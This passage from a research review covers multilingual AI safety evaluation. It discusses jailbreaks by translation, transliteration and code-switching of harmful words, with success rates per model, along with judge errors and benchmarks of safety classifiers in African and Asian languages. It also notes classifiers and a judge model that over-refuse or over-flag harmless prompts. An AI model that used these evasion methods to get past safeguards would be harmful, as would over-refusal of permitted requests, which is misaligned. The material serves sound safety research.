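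The low rates after transliteration seem more likely to come from a processing error than from a real improvement in safety. Qwen's jailbreak rate for Scots Gaelic was 90% after plain translation and 0% after transliteration, even though Scots Gaelic is already written in Latin letters and should have changed very little. The rate for Yoruba fell from 75% to 0%. Losing tone marks could have changed some Yoruba words, but this can't explain the Scots Gaelic result. The high rates are more believable but may include misunderstandings. The Chinese prompts had no tone marks, which makes many words ambiguous, and a model that misread the request and answered something else would count as jailbroken.

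**Code-switching.** The researchers translated only the words that made a request harmful and left the rest in English. The attack stayed effective down to the lowest tier. Its success rates in Yoruba were 62% on Aya and 82% on Llama, and in Guarani they were 42% and 46%. The researchers call it the most broadly applicable attack in the benchmark, though plain Yoruba requests worked better against Llama, succeeding every time.

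### How Minionese explains the failures

Ifebi and colleagues also examined the models' activations. They treat recognising harm and refusing as separate steps.

To study the first step, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to separate harmful requests from their harmless counterparts. In Tiers 1 to 3, the probes had an AUC of at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards. For Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell towards chance in the late layers.

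For the second step, they used English requests to find a *refusal direction*. They subtracted the model's average activations on requests it answered from its average activations on requests it refused, then scaled the result to length 1:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{refused}} - \bar{h}_{\text{answered}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{refused}} - \bar{h}_{\text{answered}} \rVert}$$

In their account, the model refuses a request with activations $h$ when $\hat{r} \cdot h$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

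Suppose the threshold for refusal is 3. In English, harmful requests score about 5 and harmless ones about 1, so the model refuses only the harmful ones. In Swahili, harmful requests score about 2 and harmless ones about 0.5. A probe could still tell them apart, but neither reaches the threshold, so the model answers both. The researchers call this "subthreshold activation" and consider it the main problem in Tier 3. In Tier 4, the representation of harm itself weakens, so lowering the threshold would help less.

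They also measured the angle between the directions that encode harm in English and in each other language. It was 40–65° in Tier 1 and close to 90° in Tier 4, where 90° means no overlap. These angles probably overstate the difference between languages. A probe fitted to a few hundred examples in thousands of dimensions picks up a lot of noise, so even two probes trained on separate samples of English would not align perfectly.

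The evidence about the mechanism also differs between models. Languages with a stronger harm signal had a weaker refusal signal in Aya (r = −0.79) and Llama (r = −0.68), but a stronger one in Qwen (r = 0.53). All of this evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not alter the activations to see whether refusals returned. The main measurements also used plain translations. The researchers' explanation that code-switching disrupts how the model identifies the language is therefore still a hypothesis.

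### Mixtures of two languages

Minionese always translates the harmful words, so it cannot separate the effect of hiding those words from the effect of mixing languages. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) translated either the harmful subject of a request or the requested action ("write a script") into Chinese or Spanish, and compared the two versions across 190 requests.

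Mistral Small 4 refused 13.7 percentage points less often when the harmful part was in Spanish than when the rest of the prompt was. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, the differences were about 5 points or less and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For GPT-5.4-mini, they were under 2 points. The harmful part also tends to be longer, so translating it changes more of the prompt. These results suggest that the position of the foreign words matters little for most models. Both versions mixed languages, so the results don't show how much mixing weakens refusal overall.

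Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, compared English prompts with prompts that mixed English and one of ten other languages. The mixed prompts used the other language for the grammar and about 60% of the text. Averaged over the ten languages, the attack success rate rose from 9% to 68% for Phi 4B, from 28% to 49% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 18% to 72% for Mistral 7B. In a Hindi-English example, the words that signalled harm influenced the model's output much less than their English equivalents did.

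Aswal and Jaiswal also found increases in attack success. They framed 460 harmful requests as hypothetical scenarios and rewrote them, largely by hand, in a mixture of Hindi and English in Latin letters. The attack success rate rose from 10% to 24% for GPT-4o-mini and from 6% to 34% for Llama 3 8B. When the models did not refuse, at least 98% of their answers were relevant to the request, so confusion explains little of the increase. However, neither study compares its mixed prompts with the same requests written entirely in Hindi, so Hindi alone might account for part of the effect.

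*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), a study of 12 South Asian languages, appears to find the opposite, but in a test that used only harmless tasks. The researchers surrounded each task with jailbreak instructions, asked the model to state in a fixed format whether it would comply, and counted compliance as a jailbreak. Jailbreak success fell from 75.5% in native scripts to 41.6% in Latin letters, and to 48.8% when the prompt alternated between the two. Models therefore agreed to fewer harmless tasks, perhaps because they struggled to read the text, and the drop isn't evidence that Latin letters make harmful requests safer.

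### Natural and artificial mixtures

When Hindi speakers mix in English, they usually keep Hindi grammar and replace nouns, verbs and other content words with English ones. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) describes a method for imitating this, which the researchers needed because they could not obtain real question-and-answer data in mixed Hindi and English. The method leaves pronouns, conjunctions and other function words in Hindi, since replacing them produces text that bilingual people would not write.

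By that standard, the best-known results come from very unnatural text. Song and colleagues translated every word, including function words, into a randomly chosen language. Hardly anyone speaks all eight languages in a typical prompt from Yoo, Yang and Lee. Minionese builds its code-switched prompts by inserting a word-by-word translation into an English sentence, so the translated part may not be grammatical in either language. All three studies can show what an attacker might achieve, but their rates are poor estimates of the risk when someone writes in Hinglish or Singlish, the everyday mixtures of Hindi and English in India and of several languages in Singapore.

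The prompts from Banerjee and colleagues and Aswal and Jaiswal are closer to real usage. Akinode and colleagues tried to get closer still for six African languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. For each language, a fluent bilingual speaker wrote three examples that mixed it naturally with English. A language model rewrote 343 prompts to match these examples, and human annotators corrected the results. Even so, people had originally written the prompts in English to get past a model's safeguards.

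For mixed text that people wrote themselves, the best evidence comes from image generators. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, asked students in Ghana, Nigeria and India to find prompts that produced harmful images, and let them write in whatever languages they preferred. The researchers then ran the mixed-language prompts through two filters, once as written and once with the non-English words translated into English:

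| | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged only in English | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| Flagged only as written | 1.6% | 5.0% |
| Flagged both times | 3.3% | 15.7% |

Rastogi and colleagues emphasise the first row and conclude that mixing languages can get past filters, since about 39% of the prompts that ShieldGemma flagged in English got through in their original form. But the second row, which shows the reverse, is nearly as large. One filter flagged a request for a picture of a man holding "igiya" but allowed it when the Hausa word was replaced with "rope". Overall, mixing languages made the filters inconsistent but not much more lenient. ShieldGemma flagged 5.5% of the prompts in English and 4.9% in their original form, and Perspective API flagged 20.9% and 20.6%.

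This result is far less alarming than those for artificial blends, but the test also measured filters rather than refusals. In addition, the organisers had encouraged the students to write prompts that looked harmless, which leaves a filter little to detect in any language.

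## Checks on whether the measured gap is real

Translation and grading errors can make a model look less safe in Swahili than in English, while its poor comprehension and garbled answers can make it look safer. These effects can cancel out, so a test that finds no gap needs checking as much as one that finds a large gap.

### Separating the causes statistically

Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University sent the 315 MultiJail requests in ten languages to 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. Most were small, fast versions such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results may not apply to the companies' largest models. The researchers ran most of the models at four levels of randomness, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times. GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million answers.

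The team analysed the grades with item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the models are the students, the requests are the questions, and a safe answer counts as correct. The probability of a safe answer from model $j$ to request $i$ in language $L$ is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big).$$

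The function σ turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 2 becomes 88%. The other symbols are:

- θ: how safe the model is in general.
- δ: how much safer or less safe this model is in this language than in English.
- β: how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- γ: how much harder the language makes every request, for every model.
- τ: how much harder this particular request is in this language, once the other terms have had their effect.
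- α: how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

For English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

In an invented example with θ = 1.5, β = 0.5 and α = 2, the model answers safely in English with probability σ(2 × (1.5 − 0.5)) = σ(2), or 88%. If δ = −0.2 and γ = 0.1 for Swahili, a request with no special problem in that language (τ = 0) gets a safe answer with probability σ(2 × (1.3 − 0.6)) = σ(1.4), or 80%. If τ is 0.7, the probability falls to σ(2 × (1.3 − 1.3)) = σ(0), or 50%. A raw success rate would show only the drop from 88% to 50%. Under the formula, 8 points of that drop come from the model and the language, and the other 30 come from something about that request in Swahili, such as a mistranslation.

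The grades alone cannot determine all these values. For example, raising one language's γ by 1 and lowering every τ in that language by 1 would leave every prediction unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked 40 "anchor" requests that seemed about equally hard in every language and held their τ close to zero.

They tested this method on simulated data where they knew the right anchors. When half of the requests had language-specific gaps in a realistic mix of directions, 27% of the chosen anchors were wrong. When all the gaps made requests harder, 60% were wrong, which is worse than choosing at random. The split between γ and τ is therefore approximate. Still, including τ improved predictions of held-out answers (AUC rose from 0.887 to 0.939), so it captures something real.

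### Models that were less safe in English

The model was least safe in English in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. The raw rates show the same pattern, so it doesn't depend on the anchors. But configurations of the same model behave alike, and when the team counted each model once, the pattern appeared in six of 16. DeepSeek gave unsafe answers only about 3% of the time overall, so its differences between languages were probably small.

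Grok's were large, especially in the versions that answer without a reasoning stage:

| Unsafe answers | English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| All Grok configurations | 22.0% | 12.3% |
| Without reasoning | 35.4% | 18.8% |
| With reasoning | 10.0% | 6.8% |

GPT models more often had the expected pattern, with their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

Grok might have looked safer in Bengali because it didn't understand the requests. The team used GPT-4.1-mini to flag answers that showed signs of incomprehension, which made up 2.2% of Grok's answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Javanese had the highest share, at 4%. Removing the flagged answers raised Grok's unsafe rate in Javanese from 15.4% to 16.1%, still six points below its rate in English.

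The audit used a narrow definition of incomprehension, under which an answer that engaged with the request counted as normal even if it was too vague to help anyone. But Zhang and colleagues also read 300 pairs of answers from configurations that were least safe in English, and found detailed compliance in English alongside short refusals in the low-resource language. Poor comprehension is unlikely to explain those refusals.

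The requests themselves could also be more effective in English. People wrote them in English, some to get past safeguards, and translation may have weakened them. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this explains the reversal, because only some model families show it and because they found it again in 22 of 53 configurations on a second dataset, XSafety.

That second test is weaker support than it appears from the matching counts. XSafety's requests also began in English, and the set of 22 configurations changed, with eight Grok configurations no longer showing the reversal and eight GPT configurations now showing it. It seems safe to conclude that some models are less safe in English on these requests, but not that this is a fixed trait of a particular model. The cause of the reversal is unknown.

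Answers in low-resource languages also varied more from one run to the next. This matters for any test that counts an attack as successful if one of several attempts works. In an invented example, a model always fails on 10 of 100 English requests and never on the others. In Swahili, it fails on every request 10% of the time. The average failure rate is 10% in both languages. With ten attempts per request, however, the English rate stays at 10%, while the Swahili rate rises to

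$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 2 in English and found that, at most settings, more randomness left the success rate of a single attempt at around 20% but raised the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts.

### Translation errors

Translation quality explained very little of the request-specific gap (τ). Automatic quality scores correlated with τ at about −0.10, accounting for roughly 1% of its variance. When native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 of the translations, the correlation was even weaker (−0.01).

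But the native speakers also rated 40 of MultiJail's 945 translations as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, even though the translations were supposed to be the work of native speakers. The worst mistakes caused some of the largest gaps. In Bengali, a request about hot-wiring a car had become a question about warming one up, and in another request "drugs" had become "medicine".

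The car request also affects one of Zhang and colleagues' broader findings, that the largest gaps cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons. Among the 100 largest gaps, theft has the highest average τ, at 4.02, but seven of its 18 entries are the car request in different languages. Without those seven, the average for theft falls to about 2.1, slightly below discrimination at 2.2. Weapons still fit the claim, with an average of 2.7.

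Some large gaps remained even when the translation was perfect. Native speakers examined 30 such cases and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. For example, one request mentioned the FBI and American extradition law, which may mean less to a Bengali reader.

Marx and Dunaiski reached almost the opposite conclusion, calling translation quality "the critical factor" in their multi-turn attacks and reporting correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between it and attack success. Correlations that high probably compare averages for whole languages, and there were only four besides English. Afrikaans had the best translations and the highest success rate, but it is also by far the closest of the four to English, so models may handle it better for that reason.

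Both findings can hold because they concern different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues compared requests within each language, after removing effects shared by the whole language. If every Swahili translation were somewhat worse than every Italian one, the difference would appear in γ and not in τ. Their 1% is therefore little evidence about whether translation quality explains differences between languages.

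Translation errors can make a model look safer or less safe, depending on the kind of attack. In a plain request, an error may hide the harm and make the model more likely to answer. Zhang and colleagues found a weak tendency for better translations to draw more safe answers. Deng and colleagues found that machine translations drew unsafe answers 11.15% of the time, compared with 10.19% for human translations. Marx and Dunaiski, however, translated long conversations that had already broken a model's safeguards in English, and an error in one of those can easily make the attack fail.

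### Weak answers that look safe

*IndicSafeEval* words each request using one of six persuasion techniques. The 13-point rise in attack success when it required English answers to Punjabi requests depended heavily on the technique. Success rose from 60% to 83% for priming, which sets up a cooperative scenario before making the request, but only from 70% to 73% for requests that invited the model to confirm a belief. Each of these four percentages appears to be based on only 30 requests.

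The increase is consistent with models writing less useful answers in Punjabi. It could also have occurred because the judge missed harm in Punjabi, but this is less likely because the judge marked slightly more attacks as successful than human graders did on 100 Punjabi answers (72% against 68%). The added instruction may also have distracted the model from the harm. Telling the model to answer in Punjabi would have helped test this by adding an instruction without changing the language.

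The results for another model in the same study are even harder to interpret. Llama-3-Nanda-10B, trained mainly on Hindi and English, gave harmful answers to 68% of the Hindi requests and 23% of the Punjabi ones. The judge recorded clear refusals for 55% of the Punjabi requests, but some of these may have been garbled answers, because its five-point scale ran from refusal to full compliance and had no score for garbled text.

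*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* left out the 25 copyright requests in its sample of 100 from HarmBench because they measured the model's ability rather than its safety. Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. On the other 75 requests, it gave no unsafe answers in English, compared with 35 out of 375 in the five other languages.

The paper gives a p-value of 0.0013 for this difference. That calculation treats the 375 answers as independent, although they come from the same 75 requests in five languages. Comparing English with one other language at the average rate (0 of 75 against 7 of 75) gives a p-value of about 0.007. Chance is therefore still an unlikely explanation, and grading error is a more serious concern.

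### Errors by the judge

Most of these studies depend on an LLM judge, and many researchers use only one. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual or low-resource work, on tasks ranging from translation to safety. Only one of the papers combined the verdicts of several judges.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge can create a gap between two equally safe systems, and the same reasoning applies to one model in two languages. A judge has a recall and a false-positive rate, just as a safety classifier does. On average, the measured success rate is

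$$\text{measured rate} = \text{recall} \times \text{true rate} + \text{false-positive rate} \times (1 - \text{true rate}).$$

Suppose that a model really gives harmful answers 5% of the time in both English and Swahili, and that the judge catches 90% of them in both. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers in English and 8% in Swahili (all invented figures), the measured rates are

$$\text{English: } 0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.01 \times 0.95 \approx 5.5\%$$

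$$\text{Swahili: } 0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.08 \times 0.95 \approx 12.1\%$$

The test then shows a false gap of more than six points. False alarms matter most when real failures are rare, because there are more harmless answers to misjudge.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* acknowledges that nobody checked its classifier's labels, including the six behind its 24% rate for one group of Yoruba requests. If the classifier wrongly flagged about 9% of harmless answers outside English and none in English, those errors alone could have produced the entire result.

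Zhang and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5.2, much more thoroughly. Two authors graded 300 answers, 30 per language, and agreed with GPT-5.2 on whether an answer was safe 93.2% and 96.6% of the time. They had help from native speakers in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and used Google Translate for the other languages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded 9,450 answers. The three models agreed least in Javanese (a kappa of 0.66) and most in Korean (0.80).

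The choice of judge still changed the results. With Claude as the judge, GPT-4o-mini's unsafe rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7%, and the least safe Grok configuration's rate rose from 28.8% to 32.7%. These shifts are too small to explain Grok's reversal, but a three-point gap between languages could easily depend on the judge.

Judges don't always disagree with people more often in languages with fewer resources. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that government AI safety institutes and similar bodies ran jointly on two open-weight models in ten languages. The judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu answers, 10.6% of Mandarin answers and no more than 5% of Kiswahili answers.

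The most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. The judge often accepted these answers, making the model look safer than it is. The judge in *IndicSafeEval* had the opposite bias, counting 4 to 8 points more successful attacks than human graders in all four Indian languages. A correction from one test therefore can't be applied to another.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, isolated the effect of language on the judge. They translated pairs of English requests and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, and used six LLM judges to grade every version. A consistent judge would give all six versions of an answer the same grade, unless translation had changed the meaning.

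On requests about violence and crime, GPT-4o-mini's safety verdicts matched across languages 85% of the time, and the other five judges' matched at least 94% of the time. Agreement was less reliable for advice in fields such as finance, where Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts matched 80% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's matched 100% of the time, but only because it gave every answer the same verdict, so high agreement doesn't show that a judge can tell safe answers from unsafe ones.

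### Controls for a sound test

Each harmful request should be paired with a harmless one that has similar wording. If a model answers both in Yoruba but only the harmless one in English, it is failing in Yoruba to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which refusal training should teach it to do. Aziz and colleagues applied this control across 23 languages. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones, while the models continued to answer harmless requests. This pattern is much better evidence of a safety gap than a low refusal rate alone.

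The tester should then repeat every request, including the English ones, and report the average for a single attempt. Zhang and colleagues simulated models that differed only in their general safety. General safety accounted for 24% of the variation in the results with one run per request, and 73% with ten. The choice of summary measure also affects rankings, even with good data. When the team ranked its configurations by θ instead of raw success rate, 43% moved at least ten places.

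Native speakers should check the requests before the test and a sample of the answers after it, and they should check for more than literal accuracy. In the joint government test, one request meant to encourage copyright infringement involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese annotators judged the answers by Canadian law, under which the poem's copyright had expired, so the request involved no infringement for the model to refuse.

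Checks on the answers should produce a separate recall and false-positive rate for the judge in each language. One overall agreement figure can't do this, because a judge can have the same accuracy in two languages and still make opposite kinds of errors. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, shows that a larger check is feasible. Eighteen bilingual annotators graded 3,000 answers, and their agreement with GPT-4o averaged a kappa of 0.63 across languages. With separate error rates, a tester can also correct the result:

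$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

In the invented Swahili example, this gives (0.121 − 0.08) / (0.9 − 0.08), which returns the true rate of 5%.

Finally, graders need to record whether the model understood the request and whether its answer was useful, separately from whether it refused. Harmless tasks can also help show whether a model is able to answer in a given language. Akinode and colleagues found that off-target answers to harmless prompts were more common in African languages than in English, even though refusal rates showed no clear difference. If a model can't explain how to service a bicycle in isiXhosa, it may fail to explain how to steal one for the same reason, so that failure is weak evidence that its refusal training works in that language.

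## Benchmarks of safety classifiers

Researchers test a safety classifier by running it on prompts already labelled safe or unsafe and counting its mistakes. The classifier's output is also a label, so the test doesn't need an LLM judge, one of the main sources of error in refusal tests. The result still depends on who wrote the prompts, who labelled them and how many are harmful.

### Translated English prompts

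The cheapest way to test another language is to translate an English test set. Shan and colleagues (2025), in *SEALGuard*, put 29,604 English prompts through Google Translate to get versions in nine languages used in Southeast Asia, including Burmese, Khmer and Lao. They call the result SEALSBench. Three classifiers flagged these shares of the unsafe prompts:

| | English | Nine other languages |
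|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 58.78% | 49.63% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 59.74% | 29.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 45% | 45% |

The smallest classifier did no better than flagging prompts at random, so its seemingly equal protection of every language is not a sign of good coverage. Its precision over the whole test was 36%, the same as the share of test prompts that are unsafe. The cause may be how Shan and colleagues ran it. When Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues tested the same model in *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), it separated safe from unsafe English prompts well and wrongly flagged only 12% of the safe ones.

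Shan and colleagues also report that Llama Guard 3 8B caught 41% of jailbreak prompts across all ten languages, 18 percentage points below its rate for plain requests in English. This comparison changes both the language and the kind of attack, so the drop can't be attributed to language.

Their own classifier, SEALGuard, is a Southeast Asian chat model with seven billion parameters that they fine-tuned on 5% of the dataset. Fine-tuning raised its recall from 15% to 97%, with a precision of 99%. The test is very easy for SEALGuard because the training and test prompts come from the same collections. All the safe prompts come from one collection of everyday instructions and all the unsafe prompts from others, so a classifier could do well by learning to tell the collections apart, without learning much about harm.

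A translated test set also contains only the harms that its English authors thought of.

### Harms that depend on local knowledge

Thai annotators labelled as harmful a request for a post insisting that sky lanterns don't disturb aircraft, but Llama Guard 3 8B classified the request as safe, even in English. The classifier flagged a request for a newsletter telling people in Myanmar that they may touch Buddhist monks without asking, although local annotators considered that request acceptable.

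Both examples come from SEA-SafeguardBench, which covers seven Southeast Asian languages. It has three parts:

- 600 prompts per language from English benchmarks, which speakers corrected after machine translation.
- Prompts about local topics that native speakers wrote themselves.
- 215 prompts per country about things that people there should not do.

Every prompt exists in English and in a local language, so Tasawong and colleagues could change the language while keeping the subject the same. Their main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision over all levels of recall and so doesn't depend on a threshold. Switching from English to a local language lowered the classifiers' scores by 5 to 6 points on average. Switching from general prompts to prompts about local taboos lowered them by about 36 points, whichever language the prompts were in.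 Tasawong and colleagues conclude that the classifiers lack knowledge of the region's cultures.

The 36-point drop in AUPRC overstates the problem. A classifier that scores prompts at random has an AUPRC equal to the share of prompts that are harmful. The published false-positive rates imply that this share was 58% for the general prompts and only 22% for those about taboos, so a random classifier would also have lost 36 points. In the set for Myanmar, only eight of the 215 prompts counted as harmful. But detection also worsened. Llama Guard 3 8B's scores on the English versions imply that it caught about 79% of the harmful general prompts but only half of the harmful prompts about taboos, at similar false-positive rates (12% and 10%).

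On the general prompts, classifiers also fail differently from one another in the same language. Each cell of this table gives the percentage of harmful prompts caught, calculated from the published F1 scores and false-positive rates, and then the percentage of harmless prompts wrongly flagged.

| | English | Tamil | Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79 / 12 | 69 / 11 | 57 / 11 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 70 / 9 | 77 / 45 | 65 / 36 |
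| OpenAI Moderation | 54 / 5 | 12 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97 / 44 | 97 / 63 | 97 / 71 |

Llama Guard 3 missed more harmful prompts in Tamil and Burmese than in English. Its successor, Llama Guard 4, flagged nearly half of the harmless Tamil prompts. OpenAI Moderation flagged nothing in Burmese. Gemma 3, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a classifier, caught almost all harmful prompts but also flagged most of the harmless Burmese ones.

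Changing the threshold could fix some of these failures. Llama Guard 3's F1 peaked when it flagged prompts with a score of about 0.1 or more, well below the usual cut-off of 0.5. In Burmese its AUPRC is 85.7, far above the 58 that random scores would give, so a lower threshold should catch some of the harmful prompts it misses. OpenAI Moderation's AUPRC in Burmese is 58.3, which is no better than chance, so changing the threshold would not help.

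Training on local material may help more. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Guard*, generated 870,000 examples per language about Southeast Asian cultures and trained classifiers on them. On culturally specific prompts, the largest classifier scored an AUPRC of 79.5, against 75.1 for Google's ShieldGemma. The gap was much larger for classifying responses (75.2 against 55.2). The group had designed the benchmark used for this comparison, which may have favoured its classifiers. Native speakers rated about 8% of a sample of the training examples as poor in both writing and labelling, most of them in Burmese.

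### AfriGuard

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. Its ten categories of harm draw on existing lists, company policies and African writing on AI safety. Grok 3, a model from xAI, wrote scenarios set in particular African countries, and native speakers rated whether each was plausible and true to local life. About 85% of the ratings for the Wolof scenarios were favourable, as were almost all of those for the other languages.

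For each scenario, Grok wrote two safe and two unsafe prompts in English. In one scenario, fraudsters pose as aid agencies serving refugees in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. One safe prompt is a question about how to register a charity there, and one unsafe prompt is a request for a fraudulent fundraising email. Both prompts have the same setting, so a classifier can't do well just by reacting to words such as "Goma".

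Three native speakers labelled each English prompt. Google Translate then produced the African-language version, which annotators checked and corrected. The test set has 982 to 1,000 prompts per language.

Nearly half of the dedicated safety classifiers had a weighted F1 of 53.1 or lower. Weighted F1 combines the F1 for unsafe prompts with the F1 for safe ones. About half of the prompts are unsafe, so random guessing would score around 50. ShieldGemma 9B averaged 53.1 in the African languages, higher than the version three times its size.

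Llama Guard and WildGuard mainly missed harmful prompts. The other dedicated classifiers mainly flagged harmless ones, so they would be more likely to block a question from someone in Goma about registering a charity.

General-purpose models did better than the dedicated classifiers when Azime and colleagues asked them to judge the prompts. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, an open model adapted to African languages, averaged 90.6. Most commercial models also did well, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points lower than in English. The task is therefore quite feasible in these languages, and unreadable prompts don't explain the dedicated classifiers' low scores.

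Most of the dedicated classifiers in the comparison date from 2023 to 2025, while many of the general-purpose models came out in 2026, so the results don't show that specialising a model for safety makes it worse. The test also leaves out newer products with wider language coverage, such as Qwen3Guard.

The models were much worse at identifying the type of harm than at detecting harm. Even the best models averaged about 55 across the ten categories, and no model scored above 17 on prompts about ethical and moral risk, which includes manipulation and deception. The categories overlap, and annotators had to choose the most apparent one, so some answers counted as errors may be reasonable second choices.

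Real messages are probably harder to classify than AfriGuard's prompts. AfriGuard's researchers told Grok to write safe prompts that were benign and unsafe ones that were "highly dangerous or illegal", which leaves out most cases in between. Annotators agreed almost perfectly on the labels, with an average kappa of 0.985. In SEA-SafeguardBench, people disagreed often enough that its researchers added a third label, "sensitive". All of AfriGuard's scenarios also came from Grok, which the team chose partly because other models refused to write about sensitive topics. Native speakers could reject false scenarios but couldn't add harms that Grok had omitted.

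### Responses and incidental non-assistance

Azime and colleagues also had ten models respond to the prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, graded the responses for how well they handled the risk and how well they were written. These are some of the scores out of 100:

| | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Writing, African languages | Writing, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
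| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The gap between languages is very small for the best model and very large for the weakest. Classifier scores can be a poor guide to a model's behaviour. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B was the best open model at labelling prompts, but its own responses to them scored only 55.1 for safety.

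A model can get a low safety score without helping with anything harmful, because the grading instructions also give no credit for incidental non-assistance, where a response fails to help only because it is incoherent, incomplete, irrelevant or in the wrong language. Azime and colleagues often found such responses in African languages. Llama 3.1 8B's writing score fell from 74.1 to 8.4, so garbled text probably accounts for much of its low safety score.

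It makes sense not to credit a model for safety when it fails to give useful answers to harmful requests only because its Hausa is poor, since that protection is temporary. If the next version learns better Hausa and its refusal training stays the same, it may start answering the same requests usefully.

Finding a suitable model to act as judge was difficult. Claude Fable 5 failed to return a verdict on 71% of the unsafe prompts in African languages and 63% of those in English, apparently because of its own safeguards. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed on 36% of those in African languages and 5% of those in English. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always gave a verdict, but it belongs to the same family as the top-scoring model and may be biased towards that model's style. Human reviewers agreed with 87% to 96% of GPT-5.6 Sol's classifications in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba, which makes a large bias less likely.

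### Models trained on AfriGuard

The team trained a classifier with 270 million parameters, small enough for cheap hardware, on its own data and English prompts generated for 40 countries. The classifier was competitive with ShieldGemma 9B, which is more than 30 times larger but had scored close to chance on this test. The small classifier also had the advantage of training on prompts written by Grok, which wrote the test prompts too. Its training data included none of the test scenarios, but it did reflect Grok's way of writing safe and unsafe prompts.

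A second small model detects whether a response is a refusal. It scored above 90 F1 in both English and the African languages, while an existing multilingual detector scored below 70. The existing detector was not trained on African languages and could process only 512 tokens.

The refusal detector may have learned to judge the prompt and ignore the response. It reads both, but in AfriGuard every unsafe prompt has a refusal and every safe prompt has a helpful answer, so a detector could get a perfect score from the prompt alone. On real output, it would then report a refusal even when a model had answered a harmful request. Testing it on unsafe prompts with compliant answers would show whether it ignores the response.

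Azime and colleagues also fine-tuned chat models in two ways. "Plain" training used only prompts and good responses. "Structured" training taught the model to state a safety label and a category before responding. These are the safety scores in African languages:

| | Before | Plain | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Earth | 50.3 | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | 50.5 | 73.9 | 38.5 |

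Plain training replaced many garbled responses with proper refusals. It also raised Tiny Aya Earth's weighted F1 at labelling prompts from 75.5 to 86.8, although the training examples contained no labels. However, it lowered AfriqueQwen3.5 4B's score for cultural understanding from 58.2 to 47.8. Structured training made that model worse on every measure of its responses, including in English.

### UbuntuGuard

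*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a classifier can apply a written policy to a conversation, rather than fixed categories of harm, which are a poor fit for rules that differ between countries. The benchmark began with questions from 155 African experts, including doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how an assistant should respond in the country concerned. Two other models then wrote conversations in which the assistant followed the rules or broke at least one.

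Google Translate put the rules and conversations into ten African languages. The researchers compared three conditions, with these F1 scores:

| | All English | African conversation, English rules | All in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dedicated classifiers** | | | |
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
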